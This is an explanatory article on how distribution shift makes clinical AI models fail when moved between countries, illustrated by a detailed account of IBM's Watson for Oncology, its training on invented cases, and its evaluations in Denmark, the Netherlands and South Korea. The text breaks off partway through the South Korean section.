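# Why clinical AI built in one country can fail in another

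## What changes when a clinical AI system moves to another country

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a treatment. Most current systems contain a model, a mathematical function that developers have fitted to data on past patients. The data usually come from one hospital or a handful in one country. Hospitals elsewhere that buy or try the system often find that it does worse on their patients than the developers reported.

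Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. Warner used probabilities from his own site, and the model failed on outside data. A decade later, Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis itself was flawed, because the accuracy of observations, the frequency of diseases and even the definitions of findings varied from place to place. Lasko and his co-authors are less pessimistic, but they still think developers should normally expect a model to fail at a new site.

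Moving a clinical AI system to another country differs from moving it across town mainly because more changes at once. Patients differ in age, diet and diseases. Doctors order different tests, run them on different machines and write their notes in another language. They may also follow different guidelines, which are published rules for diagnosing or treating a condition, usually from a national or professional body.

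### What the model learns

Developers train a model on examples that pair a patient's data with a label. The data might include an age, blood results, an X-ray or a page of notes, and the label is the answer the model should give for that patient. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label Y given the data X. Training doesn't check whether a label is true of the patient, so it matters a lot where the labels came from.

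Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use photographs of skin lesions as an example. A lesion's label can come from a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines the tissue, or from a doctor who looks at the skin and judges the lesion benign, suspicious or malignant. To distinguish the two, they imagine someone editing the photograph, which would not change the biopsy result but might change the doctor's verdict. A model trained on verdicts therefore learns how certain doctors judge lesions, whereas biopsy results would teach it how cancer looks. But doctors only biopsy lesions that worry them, so a dataset of biopsy results leaves out the harmless-looking majority.

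Other labels come from a guideline. "Hypertension" in a patient's record means that a blood pressure reading passed a limit that a committee chose, and a model trained on such records learns that limit.

Systems also differ in their purpose. A diagnostic system estimates whether the patient has a condition now. A risk model estimates what will happen later. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* gives the examples of EuroSCORE, for the risk of death after heart surgery, and QRISK3, for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke caused by blocked blood flow. Other systems recommend treatment, and the right treatment depends on local drugs, costs and rules as well as on the patient.

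A model that predicts patients' risk under usual care can be wrong in a country where usual care is different. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped to use it to decide which patients could safely go home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had tended to send them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Researchers who noticed this in 2015 corrected the asthma term by hand. Lasko and colleagues think this repaired the wrong thing, because the model predicted survival with the usual hospital care, while its users needed to know what would happen without that care. In a country with few intensive care beds, the low risk predicted for asthma patients could be wrong even for those who stay in hospital.

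### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) divides these shifts by which part of the relation between X and Y changes. This section uses the same division, with slightly plainer names.

In a covariate shift, the mix of patients differs, but the link between their findings and the outcome stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on younger patients and then used in an older population. The model stays correct in principle, but its training data may include so few eighty-year-olds that its output for them is close to a guess. Castro and his co-authors note that there is no theoretical guarantee for kinds of patient missing from the training data. A pure covariate shift may also be rarer than textbooks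 suggest. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that the link to the outcome stays fixed, because an unmeasured factor can change both the mix of patients and the link.

Prevalence shift means the condition is more or less common than in the training data, while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. For example, urinary infections may resist a certain antibiotic more often in one city than in another, although patients with resistant infections have much the same histories in both.

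Concept shift means that the same findings call for a different answer. The effect can be large, as it is for diabetes in pregnancy. *Gestational diabetes mellitus in Cameroon* applied three sets of diagnostic criteria to the same group of pregnant women. Under the World Health Organization's 1999 criteria, 5.9% had the condition. The figure was 11.0% under the criteria of NICE, the British guideline body, and 17.7% under those of the IADPSG, an international association of diabetes study groups. The NICE and IADPSG criteria each identify some women the other does not, because the IADPSG sets a lower limit for blood sugar after fasting (5.1 mmol/L against 5.6) but a higher one two hours after a sugary drink (8.5 against 7.8).

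Blood pressure is a milder case. A reading of 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension under the 2025 American guideline but only "elevated" under the 2024 guideline of the European Society of Cardiology, according to the comparison in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*. Both guidelines allow drugs at that level for a patient who already has cardiovascular disease, but the European one does so only after three months of lifestyle changes. If a model moved between the United States and Europe, its diagnosis would need to change for every patient with this reading, while its drug recommendation would need to change for fewer of them.

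Recording shift is a change in the data recorded for the same patient because tests, devices, codes or note-taking differ. One clinic may weigh and measure its patients, while another asks them for their height and weight. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional hospital whose new model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails because the hospital's monitors differ from those used where the model was built. Investigators try the usual statistical remedy of giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it helps little because the monitors need calibrating. A missing test result can also mislead, since doctors mostly order a test when they suspect something, and how readily they do so varies between hospitals.

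Butler and his co-authors add that in healthcare these shifts occur together more often than alone. Moving a system to another country will usually involve several of them.

### Prevalence, worked through

The effect of prevalence shift is easy to underestimate. For example, a test with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the sick) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of the healthy) might be given to 1,000 patients in each of two places.

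| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All positive results | 260 | 116 |
| Positive results that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. It is lower in the second place because far fewer people there are sick, so false alarms among the healthy outnumber the true ones, even though the test tells sick from healthy just as well. A doctor there who trusts each alarm as a colleague in the first place does will be wrong five times out of six.

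A model that outputs probabilities can be corrected for this without retraining. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it:

new odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A prevalence of 20% is odds of 0.25, and a prevalence of 2% is odds of about 0.0204, so the multiplier is about 0.082. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to about 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%. The formula is Bayes' rule rearranged. The model's odds are the old prevalence odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical this patient's data are of the sick than of the healthy. The correction replaces the old prevalence odds with the new ones and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

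The likelihood ratio must therefore be the same in both places. Sick and healthy patients in the new country must each look like their counterparts in the old one. This can fail even when everyone defines the disease the same way. Hospital patients are generally further along in their illness than patients who visit a general practitioner, so a model trained on hospital patients has learned to recognize an advanced form of the disease.

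Concept shift breaks the assumption because the labels no longer sort patients into the same two groups. Suppose developers trained a model on the British criteria for diabetes in pregnancy and a clinic using the IADPSG criteria wanted to adapt it. Using the Cameroonian figures, the clinic would correct the prevalence from 11.0% to 17.7%, which multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.7. A woman with a fasting value of 5.3 and a normal two-hour value has the condition under the clinic's criteria, but the model puts her probability near zero, and the correction barely changes it. For a woman with values of 5.0 and 8.0, the model gives a probability near one and the correction raises it slightly, although she does not have the condition under the clinic's criteria (leaving aside a one-hour reading that the full IADPSG test also uses). No single multiplier can fix both errors. Castro and colleagues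 see no clear general solution for changed labelling rules unless one knows how the rules changed. Otherwise someone may have to relabel the data.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Developers most often report a model's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 30%, about 30 of them should have the condition. Halving every prediction would ruin the model's calibration but not change its AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

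Prevalence shift does similar damage. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks with equal numbers of each class, then tested them on sets where one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. As the imbalance grew, calibration got worse and cut-offs tuned on the balanced data no longer gave the best decisions, but the AUROC barely changed. Recalibrating the networks required only an estimate of the new prevalence, and it cut the rate of wrong decisions by a quarter on average. Few researchers seem to do this. Of 53 recent publications that used the same datasets, the team found one that mentioned recalibration. A paper that reports only the AUROC can therefore make a system look reliable even though its risk estimates will be badly off in the next country and each clinic may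 have to set its own cut-off, as with tuberculosis X-ray software.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on real patients, using models that predict whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic before the laboratory reports. The researchers trained on three American hospitals, applied the model to a fourth, and repeated this for each hospital in turn. They measured the average gap between predicted and observed rates. Where the new hospital's resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the correction shrank that gap in four cases out of five, from 0.061 to 0.037 on average. Over all 20 cases, it helped in 15. The improvement is useful but modest, and the test probably overstates it, because the researchers used the true resistance rate among the test patients, which a hospital could only know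 afterwards.

In the same project, a model's performance also dropped in a way that the correction cannot fix. The model, built only on Stanford's patients, had an AUROC of 0.838 for resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin in inpatient urine samples, but this fell to 0.738 at a hospital in North Carolina. Prevalence shift alone does not change the AUROC, so a drop this large points to other differences between the two hospitals, even though both are in the United States.

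### What a hospital can find out without labels

A hospital considering a foreign system has plenty of patient data but few checked answers for it. Some shifts in the data can be detected without those answers. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of detecting shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The first compares the model's outputs in the new place with its outputs in the old. It was better at catching changes in prevalence, as expected, since more disease should mean more high scores. But it missed nearly every change in the balance of men and women, and with 250 mammogram examinations it caught only 25% of scanner changes. The second uses another network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then compares those numbers between the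 two places. With almost any such network, it caught at least 80% of the same scanner changes.

The team then tried to identify the cause of the shift as well as detect it. Their method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the old images to match it, and checks whether the old and new images still differ. If the difference has gone, the method attributes it to prevalence. If it remains, the patients or the scanners have changed too. Identifying the cause matters because correcting for prevalence when the problem is really the scanner can make calibration much worse.

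Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that nobody can work out a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled data without assuming something about the kind of shift. Their example uses a single measurement that is low in most healthy people and higher in most sick ones. High values are more common in the new place. This could be because the disease is more common there, or because more people have high values but a given value carries the same risk as before. The measurements look identical in both cases, but the model's error rate differs. The method of Roschewitz and her co-authors would report a prevalence shift in both. It works when a change in patients or scanners leaves some further trace in the images, which is often a reasonable assumption but never a certain one.

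Concept shift can be invisible in patient data. When a country adopts new criteria for diabetes in pregnancy, women's blood sugar values don't change. If the criteria are written down, someone can find the difference by comparing the two countries' guidelines. Differences in unwritten habits, such as when local surgeons prefer to operate, can only be found by comparing the model's answers with local ones.

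That comparison is the core of external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from a place or time that played no part in building it. Godau and colleagues call it indispensable even after their own correction. But in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out that one overall score combines the effects of a faulty model and an unfamiliar set of patients. They propose splitting the new patients by how closely they resemble the old ones. Poor results among the similar patients suggest that the model is defective or that the link between findings and outcome has changed. Poor results only among the others suggest that the model was not trained on patients like them. Using Dutch records of deaths after heart valve implants, they found that in some settings a poor overall score hid groups in which the model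 did as well as it had where it was built, and in others an acceptable score hid groups in which it did badly.

### Invented patients

Real patient records are hard to obtain and often illegal to share, so developers sometimes train systems on synthetic data, meaning records of invented patients. These records differ from those of real patients, which adds another shift between training and use even before the system moves to another country.

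Experts can write the cases by hand, as they did for IBM's cancer adviser Watson for Oncology. These short written cases, called vignettes, usually include only the findings that bear on the answer. They rarely include a lost scan or a medication list that contradicts the referral letter. The label is the expert's own opinion of the right answer, which reflects the habits of the expert's hospital.

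A rule-based simulator is a program that moves an imaginary patient through states, such as from healthy to diabetic to treated, using probabilities that the programmers take from published statistics. It can get the frequency of common diseases about right, at least for the country the statistics come from. The patient records it generates contain only the gaps and contradictions that its programmers included, and if each disease has its own rules, the simulator tends to omit or get wrong the cases where one disease changes the course of another.

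A generative model learns from real records, or from text in general, and produces new records that resemble real ones. It can reproduce some of the messiness that the other methods leave out, but it handles rare combinations poorly because its training data contain few of them. It also carries over the disease frequencies of its source, and a language model asked only for "a patient with pneumonia" will tend to produce a typical textbook case.

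We can correct for the disease frequencies in a synthetic training set. Suppose half the cases in the set have a certain disease, but its real prevalence in a clinic is 2%. By the formula above, a prediction of 80% from a model trained on that set should come down to about 7.5%. But the formula works only if sick patients' records look the same in the training set and the clinic. Here they don't, because real records have blank fields and conflicting notes that no record in the training set had.

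## How Watson for Oncology was trained on invented patients

The best-known system that learned from hand-written cases is Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. IBM built the original Watson to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it won in 2011. In 2012 IBM enlisted doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a version for cancer. It began selling that version in Asia a few years later, when the system covered only a handful of cancers. By the summer of 2018, IBM said the system covered 13 cancers and was in 230 hospitals.

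Much of what outsiders know about the training comes from two articles by STAT, an American health news outlet. The first, from September 2017, was reprinted by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*; the reprint mistakenly gives the year as 2016. The second, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), draws on internal IBM slides.

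### What hospitals bought

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Linking the system to a hospital's medical records was expensive, and hospitals without the link had to type in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week doing this.

The details were attributes such as the features of the tumour, earlier treatments and how well the major organs worked. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), which IBM funded, reports 270 attributes for breast cancer, though any one case used only the relevant ones. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) needed 13 attributes to get advice on chemotherapy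 after colon cancer surgery. Their first case took ten minutes to enter, and later ones took about a minute and a half.

Within seconds, Watson sorted the possible treatments into three colour-coded groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* explains what the groups meant. "Recommended" treatments (green) had strong evidence behind them. Those "for consideration" (orange or yellow) were alternatives that a doctor might reasonably choose. "Not recommended" treatments (red) were those that had strong evidence against them or that the patient's condition ruled out.

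People did much of the reading that IBM claimed Watson could do. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, examined the appendix of a published study of Watson's advice on breast cancer and found that two oncology fellows had read the patients' records, picked out the facts Watson needed and scored them. The study did not report whether the two would have scored the same patient the same way. Coiera suspected that the fellows had done the hard part and left Watson with an easier classification task. A hospital that adopts Watson has to use its own staff for this reading, so recording shift can come from the person entering the data as well as from the record.

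### Where the ranking came from

By the end of 2015 Watson for Oncology had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician*. When a user asked about a patient, the system ranked treatments based on what doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had told it about treating patients with particular characteristics. It searched the medical text only for relevant papers to accompany that ranking.

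Watson could support a recommendation with a study of a different kind of patient. A South Korean surgeon told STAT that it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally kept taxanes for patients whose cancer had, and the supporting study Watson displayed was about those patients.

STAT's reporters watched one of the training sessions, on bladder cancer. Three oncologists, one each for surgery, radiation and drugs, worked through clinical scenarios with five IBM engineers. One scenario was a patient whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The other option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist complained that without a trial they could not know whether a treatment belonged in green,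 Watson's category for recommended treatments, but the oncologists still had to give Watson an answer.

Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to a trial. That is fair if buyers know about the bias, since a doctor with no cancer specialist nearby may well want to know what Memorial Sloan Kettering would do. But IBM's executives described the product differently. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed the bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. In 2018 another executive said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". Some buyers seem to have believed such claims. A doctor at the Florida hospital told patients that they were getting a worldwide consultation.

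### The slides of June and July 2017

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, presented the slides to colleagues in June and July 2017. STAT saw portions of them. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using synthetic cases that the hospital's doctors had made up with help from IBM's engineers. The July slides gave the number of cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Norden wrote that the number of cases had been "determined without statistical input".

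A set of 106 cases is small enough to miss rare features that affect treatment. Suppose one ovarian cancer patient in 100 has a feature that changes the right treatment. The chance that a random sample of 106 patients includes no such patient is about one in three (0.99 to the power of 106). With 635 patients, it would be about one in 600. Doctors who write cases can include the rare feature on purpose, but only if they think of it.

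Keikes and her co-authors also invented patients, but they used them to test Watson. They tried to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. They needed 190 cases for this one decision, even with only three ages and with kidney and liver disease either present or absent. IBM had 106 cases for all of ovarian cancer. A trained model can fill in some of the gaps between its examples, so it doesn't need one for every combination. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have known that 106 was enough without asking a statistician.

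The slides also claimed that the hospital's advice sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. But in the 190 colon cancer cases that Keikes and colleagues studied, Watson never recommended or suggested chemotherapy that the NCCN guideline advised against. They had chosen colon cancer partly because its guidelines are clear, and the doctors' own preferences probably matter more where guidelines are vague.

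Norden's most alarming example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. The American label for bevacizumab warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and had not reached a real patient. STAT reported that the slides did not mention harm to any patient.

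The reply matters for whether Watson hurt anyone, but it doesn't explain the error. Watson had a red category for treatments that a patient's condition rules out, and neither IBM nor the hospital explained publicly why the drug was not put there. The training cases may not have included a patient with both lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson would then have had no example in which bleeding changed the answer, and it would have recommended the same treatment for this man as for any other lung cancer patient. A system that learns from cases has to be shown such exceptions, though a pharmacist could prevent this mistake with a one-line rule.

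IBM had been supporting its sales with concordance studies, which measure how often a system's advice matches what local doctors chose. Norden told his colleagues that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely. In the breast cancer study that Coiera reviewed, for example, the hospital's doctors reconsidered only the cases in which they had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could rise but not fall. Norden also advised against a rigorous study at that point, because a bad result could embarrass IBM and damage its business.

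Norden had some interest in making the training look bad. His slides suggested that IBM's work with Cota, a company that analyses the records of real cancer patients, could improve Watson, and he left IBM for Cota in August 2017. But he was not a long-standing critic. As IBM's deputy chief health officer, he had called the results of Watson for Oncology "compelling" on IBM's blog in December 2016. The hospital also confirmed the central point, that the training cases were synthetic.

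### What a written case teaches

Suppose a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering writes a training case about the bladder cancer question above. She invents a 68-year-old man with healthy kidneys whose cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. She then marks surgery green and chemotherapy plus radiation orange. The man's attributes are the data and her colours are the label, so the system learns to give her colours for her patients. When a nurse in another country enters the details of a similar man, the system marks surgery green because this doctor would.

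IBM never explained publicly how Watson turned a patient's attributes into colour ratings for treatments, and the system may have relied more on fixed rules than on statistics. Either way, the training cases set the standard of correctness it had to match, and Suwanvecho and colleagues call them its "source of ground truth". Keikes and her co-authors suggest thinking of Watson as a model that predicts which treatment its expert trainers would recommend.

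A system trained this way can't learn anything about survival that the doctor who wrote its cases did not already believe. If nobody has run a trial of removing the bladder, for example, the doctor holds the same opinion whether the operation gives such patients two more years of life on average or none. The doctor writes the same cases with the same answers either way. The trained system is therefore also the same, and nothing in it can show whether the operation prolongs life. Where trials do exist, the doctor's opinion presumably reflects them, and the system gets the evidence second-hand.

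When only one or two doctors write the training cases for each cancer, the system cannot learn where specialists disagree. Suppose that six of a hospital's ten bladder cancer specialists would operate on a particular patient and four would not. If one of the six writes the cases, they will all favour surgery, and the system will recommend it as firmly as if all ten agreed. Nigam Shah of Stanford similarly told STAT that buyers thought they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital when they were getting that of a small subset.

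The doctor also chooses the facts about the invented patient. If she thinks kidney function should determine the choice of drug, she will write cases with clearly healthy or clearly failing kidneys. In real patients, kidney function often falls in between or hasn't been tested recently.

Training on real patients would not have solved all of this. According to the 2017 Scientific American article, later sessions on bladder cancer would use real cases from the hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the slides unless practice differed between cancers. Even then, the system was to learn which treatment the doctors preferred, not how long patients lived. Training it on survival would have raised the same problem as the asthma patients in the pneumonia model. Doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to patients fit enough to bear them, so those treatments can look better in the records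 than they are.

A hospital abroad that buys such a system faces concept shift whenever its own doctors, rightly or wrongly, would choose a different treatment for the same patient. Training the system on more cases from the same New York doctors would only make it better at predicting those doctors' choices. The next section covers how often doctors in Denmark, South Korea, Thailand and China disagreed with Watson.

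### The hospital's defence

Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that in 2014, while Watson for Oncology was in development, training had begun with the records of past patients. IBM then decided that synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's actual patients, would work better. The hospital defended this decision, saying that cancer care changes so fast that old records show outdated treatment, and that invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments than individual patients had received.

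The concern about outdated care is serious. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation. In a 2021 study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, a panel of oncologists at a Bangkok hospital reviewed in 2019 the treatments that patients there had received in 2017 and 2018, and judged some of them already out of date. The panel also judged Watson's recommendation for one patient with rectal cancer out of date. Invented cases age too, and someone has to rewrite them. Kris admitted that updating Watson was a struggle, and Norden's slides listed its slowness to absorb new research and guidelines among its faults.

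The defence supports replacing the outdated treatments in old records, but it doesn't justify replacing the patients, as IBM also did. Even if the treatment is obsolete, the record still describes a real person's age, tumour and failing kidneys. The hospital's doctors could have taken real patients from the files and marked the treatments they would choose for them today, with as many alternatives in orange as they liked. However, an old record may lack a genetic test that now decides which drug to use.

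The claim that invented cases cover a wider range of treatments is also weaker than it seems. An invented case can list five treatments where a patient's record shows one, but all five come from the same one or two doctors.

A better argument for invented patients, which the hospital did not make in its reply, is that they can cover every branch of a guideline. Most real patients have common forms of a disease, so a sample of a few hundred may not include a rare combination of features. Keikes and colleagues used invented patients for this reason. They acknowledged that their test could not measure how often Watson would agree with the guideline in practice, because they had made up the mix of patients. Inventing patients mattered less in their test, because a published guideline supplied the right answers. In Watson's training, doctors supplied both the patients and the answers, so nothing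 outside their own judgement could reveal a mistake. Jonathan Chen, also of Stanford, told STAT that he would want some check that the synthetic cases were representative.

Norden's slides proposed two remedies. IBM could add enough cases to reflect how Memorial Sloan Kettering actually practises, with a statistician setting the minimum. This would have made Watson's advice closer to the hospital's own practice, which is of limited use to a hospital in another country. Or IBM could start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each location and label Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences as its own. This would have addressed differences between countries more directly. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal. IBM said it had released 11 updates in a year, which included national guidelines for several cancers.

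### Reading real records at MD Anderson

Real records were also very hard for computers to read, which was a practical reason to avoid them. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston learned this in a separate project with IBM that began in 2012. Its Oncology Expert Advisor used Watson's technology and was meant to summarise a patient's history from the hospital's own files before suggesting treatments or clinical trials.

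Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team spent many hours on acronyms, shorthand, human errors and differences in writing style. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, a narrowed heart valve or morphine, and a doctor can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the page.

*Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, the team's own paper, gives figures from a project that used about 1,000 real patients. It measures the reading by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) with recall (the share of the facts in the record that the software finds):

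F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The software scored between 90% and 96% on facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but only 63% to 65% on the timeline of a patient's treatments. Software with 64% precision and 64% recall would miss more than a third of the treatments in the record, and more than a third of the entries in its timeline would be wrong. The difference is not surprising, because a diagnosis appears repeatedly in a cancer patient's file, while a timeline has to be pieced together from notes written months apart, some of which mention treatments that doctors planned but never gave.

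Errors in the timeline are serious in cancer care because the next treatment depends on what has already failed. In the bladder cancer example, software that missed the six rounds of chemotherapy might recommend starting chemotherapy. The advisor did much better at the later step of suggesting treatments from a patient profile, with 99.9% recall and 88% precision. As in the study that Coiera reviewed, reading the patient's records seems to have been harder for the software than choosing a treatment.

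MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project before abandoning it, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). By then the advisor could not read current patients' data because nobody had updated it for the hospital's new record system, as Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* (2017) noted. This was probably not the only cause. An audit found that the hospital had bypassed its university's purchasing rules, and Dworetzky (2017) reported that the break was attributed to the business arrangement and not to IBM's technology.

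Chin thought the lack of data was a bigger obstacle than the reading. A system must divide patients into ever smaller groups to learn which ones respond to a drug and which suffer its side effects, and she did not consider even 10,000 lung cancer patients a very big number for that. Getting more data would mean combining the records of many hospitals, each with its own shorthand and software.

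## Watson for Oncology in Denmark, South Korea, Thailand and China

Hospitals outside the United States judged Watson for Oncology mainly by how often its recommendations matched their own doctors' choices. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of the system, most of them from China and South Korea. The match rates in their tables run from 12% to 96%, both from a single Chinese study. In that study, Watson matched the doctors' choices for 5 of 42 patients with stomach cancer and 23 of 24 with ovarian cancer, so the type of cancer can evidently matter as much as the country.

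Agreement rates also depended on how researchers defined a match. Some counted a match only when the doctors chose one of Watson's green (recommended) treatments. Others also accepted the orange ones (for consideration), which could double the rate for the same patients.

### The Danish refusal

In May 2016 the Capital Region of Denmark, which runs Copenhagen's public hospitals, agreed to work with IBM for seven months on artificial intelligence in health care. As part of the project, doctors tested Watson for Oncology on 31 cases at the cancer centre of Rigshospitalet, the country's leading hospital. According to results made public in 2017, they agreed completely with Watson's advice in about a third of the cases, thought it was reasonable but did not fully agree in another third, and considered it seriously flawed in the last third.

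It is unclear whether the 31 cases were real patients. A doctor at the hospital and the press both referred to patients, but researchers who interviewed the Danish doctors describe "virtual patients". If the doctors made the cases up, they may have chosen difficult ones, which would make the result a poor guide to everyday practice. Even if the cases were a random sample of real patients, ten matches out of 31 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 50%.

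The doctors worried about the advice itself as well as the score. *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (Gadd, 2017) reports that the centre's head, Leif Panduro Jensen, said Watson had suggested drugs that a patient should never receive again because they would be fatal. The word "again" suggests that the patient had already reacted badly to them, in which case Watson had failed to account for the patient's history.

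Jensen also told STAT that Watson emphasized American studies too much and European and international ones too little. Another Danish doctor complained that Americans treated some studies as important that Europeans discard. The Danes trusted Nordic research more, partly because Nordic registries cover every cancer patient in their countries. Watson's ranking came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, not from the literature, so the Danes were probably objecting to how those doctors read the evidence.

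The hospital decided not to buy the system. Jensen told Gadd's source, the Danish engineering weekly Ingeniøren, that his centre had suggested giving Watson continuous access to the newest European methods and then retesting it, but that this did not seem to fit IBM's plans. The project's own report, IBM Danmark and Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), is much milder. It concludes that such technology needs further development and local adaptation before doctors can use it, and suggests that the region consider developing a Danish version with IBM. Two IBM directors sat on the project's steering group, which may partly explain the milder tone, though Jensen sat on it too.

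### The Dutch guideline as a yardstick

Comparing Watson with a hospital's doctors doesn't show whether disagreements come from national rules or from the doctors' personal preferences. Keikes and colleagues separated the two by using their 190 invented patients to compare Watson with the written Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. They gave a case a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and an orange flag if Watson only listed it for consideration.

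Against the Dutch guideline, 69 cases (36%) had red flags, 96 (51%) had orange flags and 25 (13%) had none. Against the American NCCN guideline, no case had a flag of either colour. This is a clear example of concept shift, because the patients and Watson's answers were the same in both comparisons and only the rules differed. The Dutch guideline is restrictive for stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes. It lets doctors consider chemotherapy only for high-risk patients, and it excludes those who cannot take the drug oxaliplatin or whose tumours have a particular fault in repairing DNA.

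These are shares of invented cases, not of real Dutch patients. The flags also mark only unsupported chemotherapy, so Watson could disagree with a guideline in other ways without being flagged. On the team's overall scale of -12 to +12, the median case scored +3 against the Dutch guideline and only +5 against the American one. Keikes and her co-authors did not assess which advice was better for patients.

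### South Korea: drugs, insurers and habits

Gil Medical Center in Incheon was the first South Korean hospital to adopt Watson. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of the hospital's cancer team for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. Watson recommended the team's choice (green) in 27 cases (41.5%) and listed it for consideration (orange) in another 30, for a total of 57 (87.7%). In the remaining eight cases, Watson either advised against the team's choice or did not list it.

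The researchers gave a reason for each of the 38 cases in which the team's choice was not green.

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| After surgery, Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation and the team chose S-1 alone | 13 |
| After surgery, Watson recommended capecitabine and oxaliplatin and the team chose S-1 alone | 6 |
| The cancer had spread, and Watson and the team chose different drug combinations | 11 |
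| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| The patient refused an expensive drug that insurance did not cover | 3 |
| Watson did not take account of the patient's medical history | 2 |

The first three rows cover 30 cases in which the regimen, or combination of treatments, differed. In 19 of them the team chose S-1, a capsule that Korean doctors use routinely but American doctors do not. It contains a drug that the body turns into the standard chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, along with two substances that slow fluorouracil's breakdown and protect the gut. American doctors also tend to give radiation after stomach surgery, while Korean doctors rely on chemotherapy alone.

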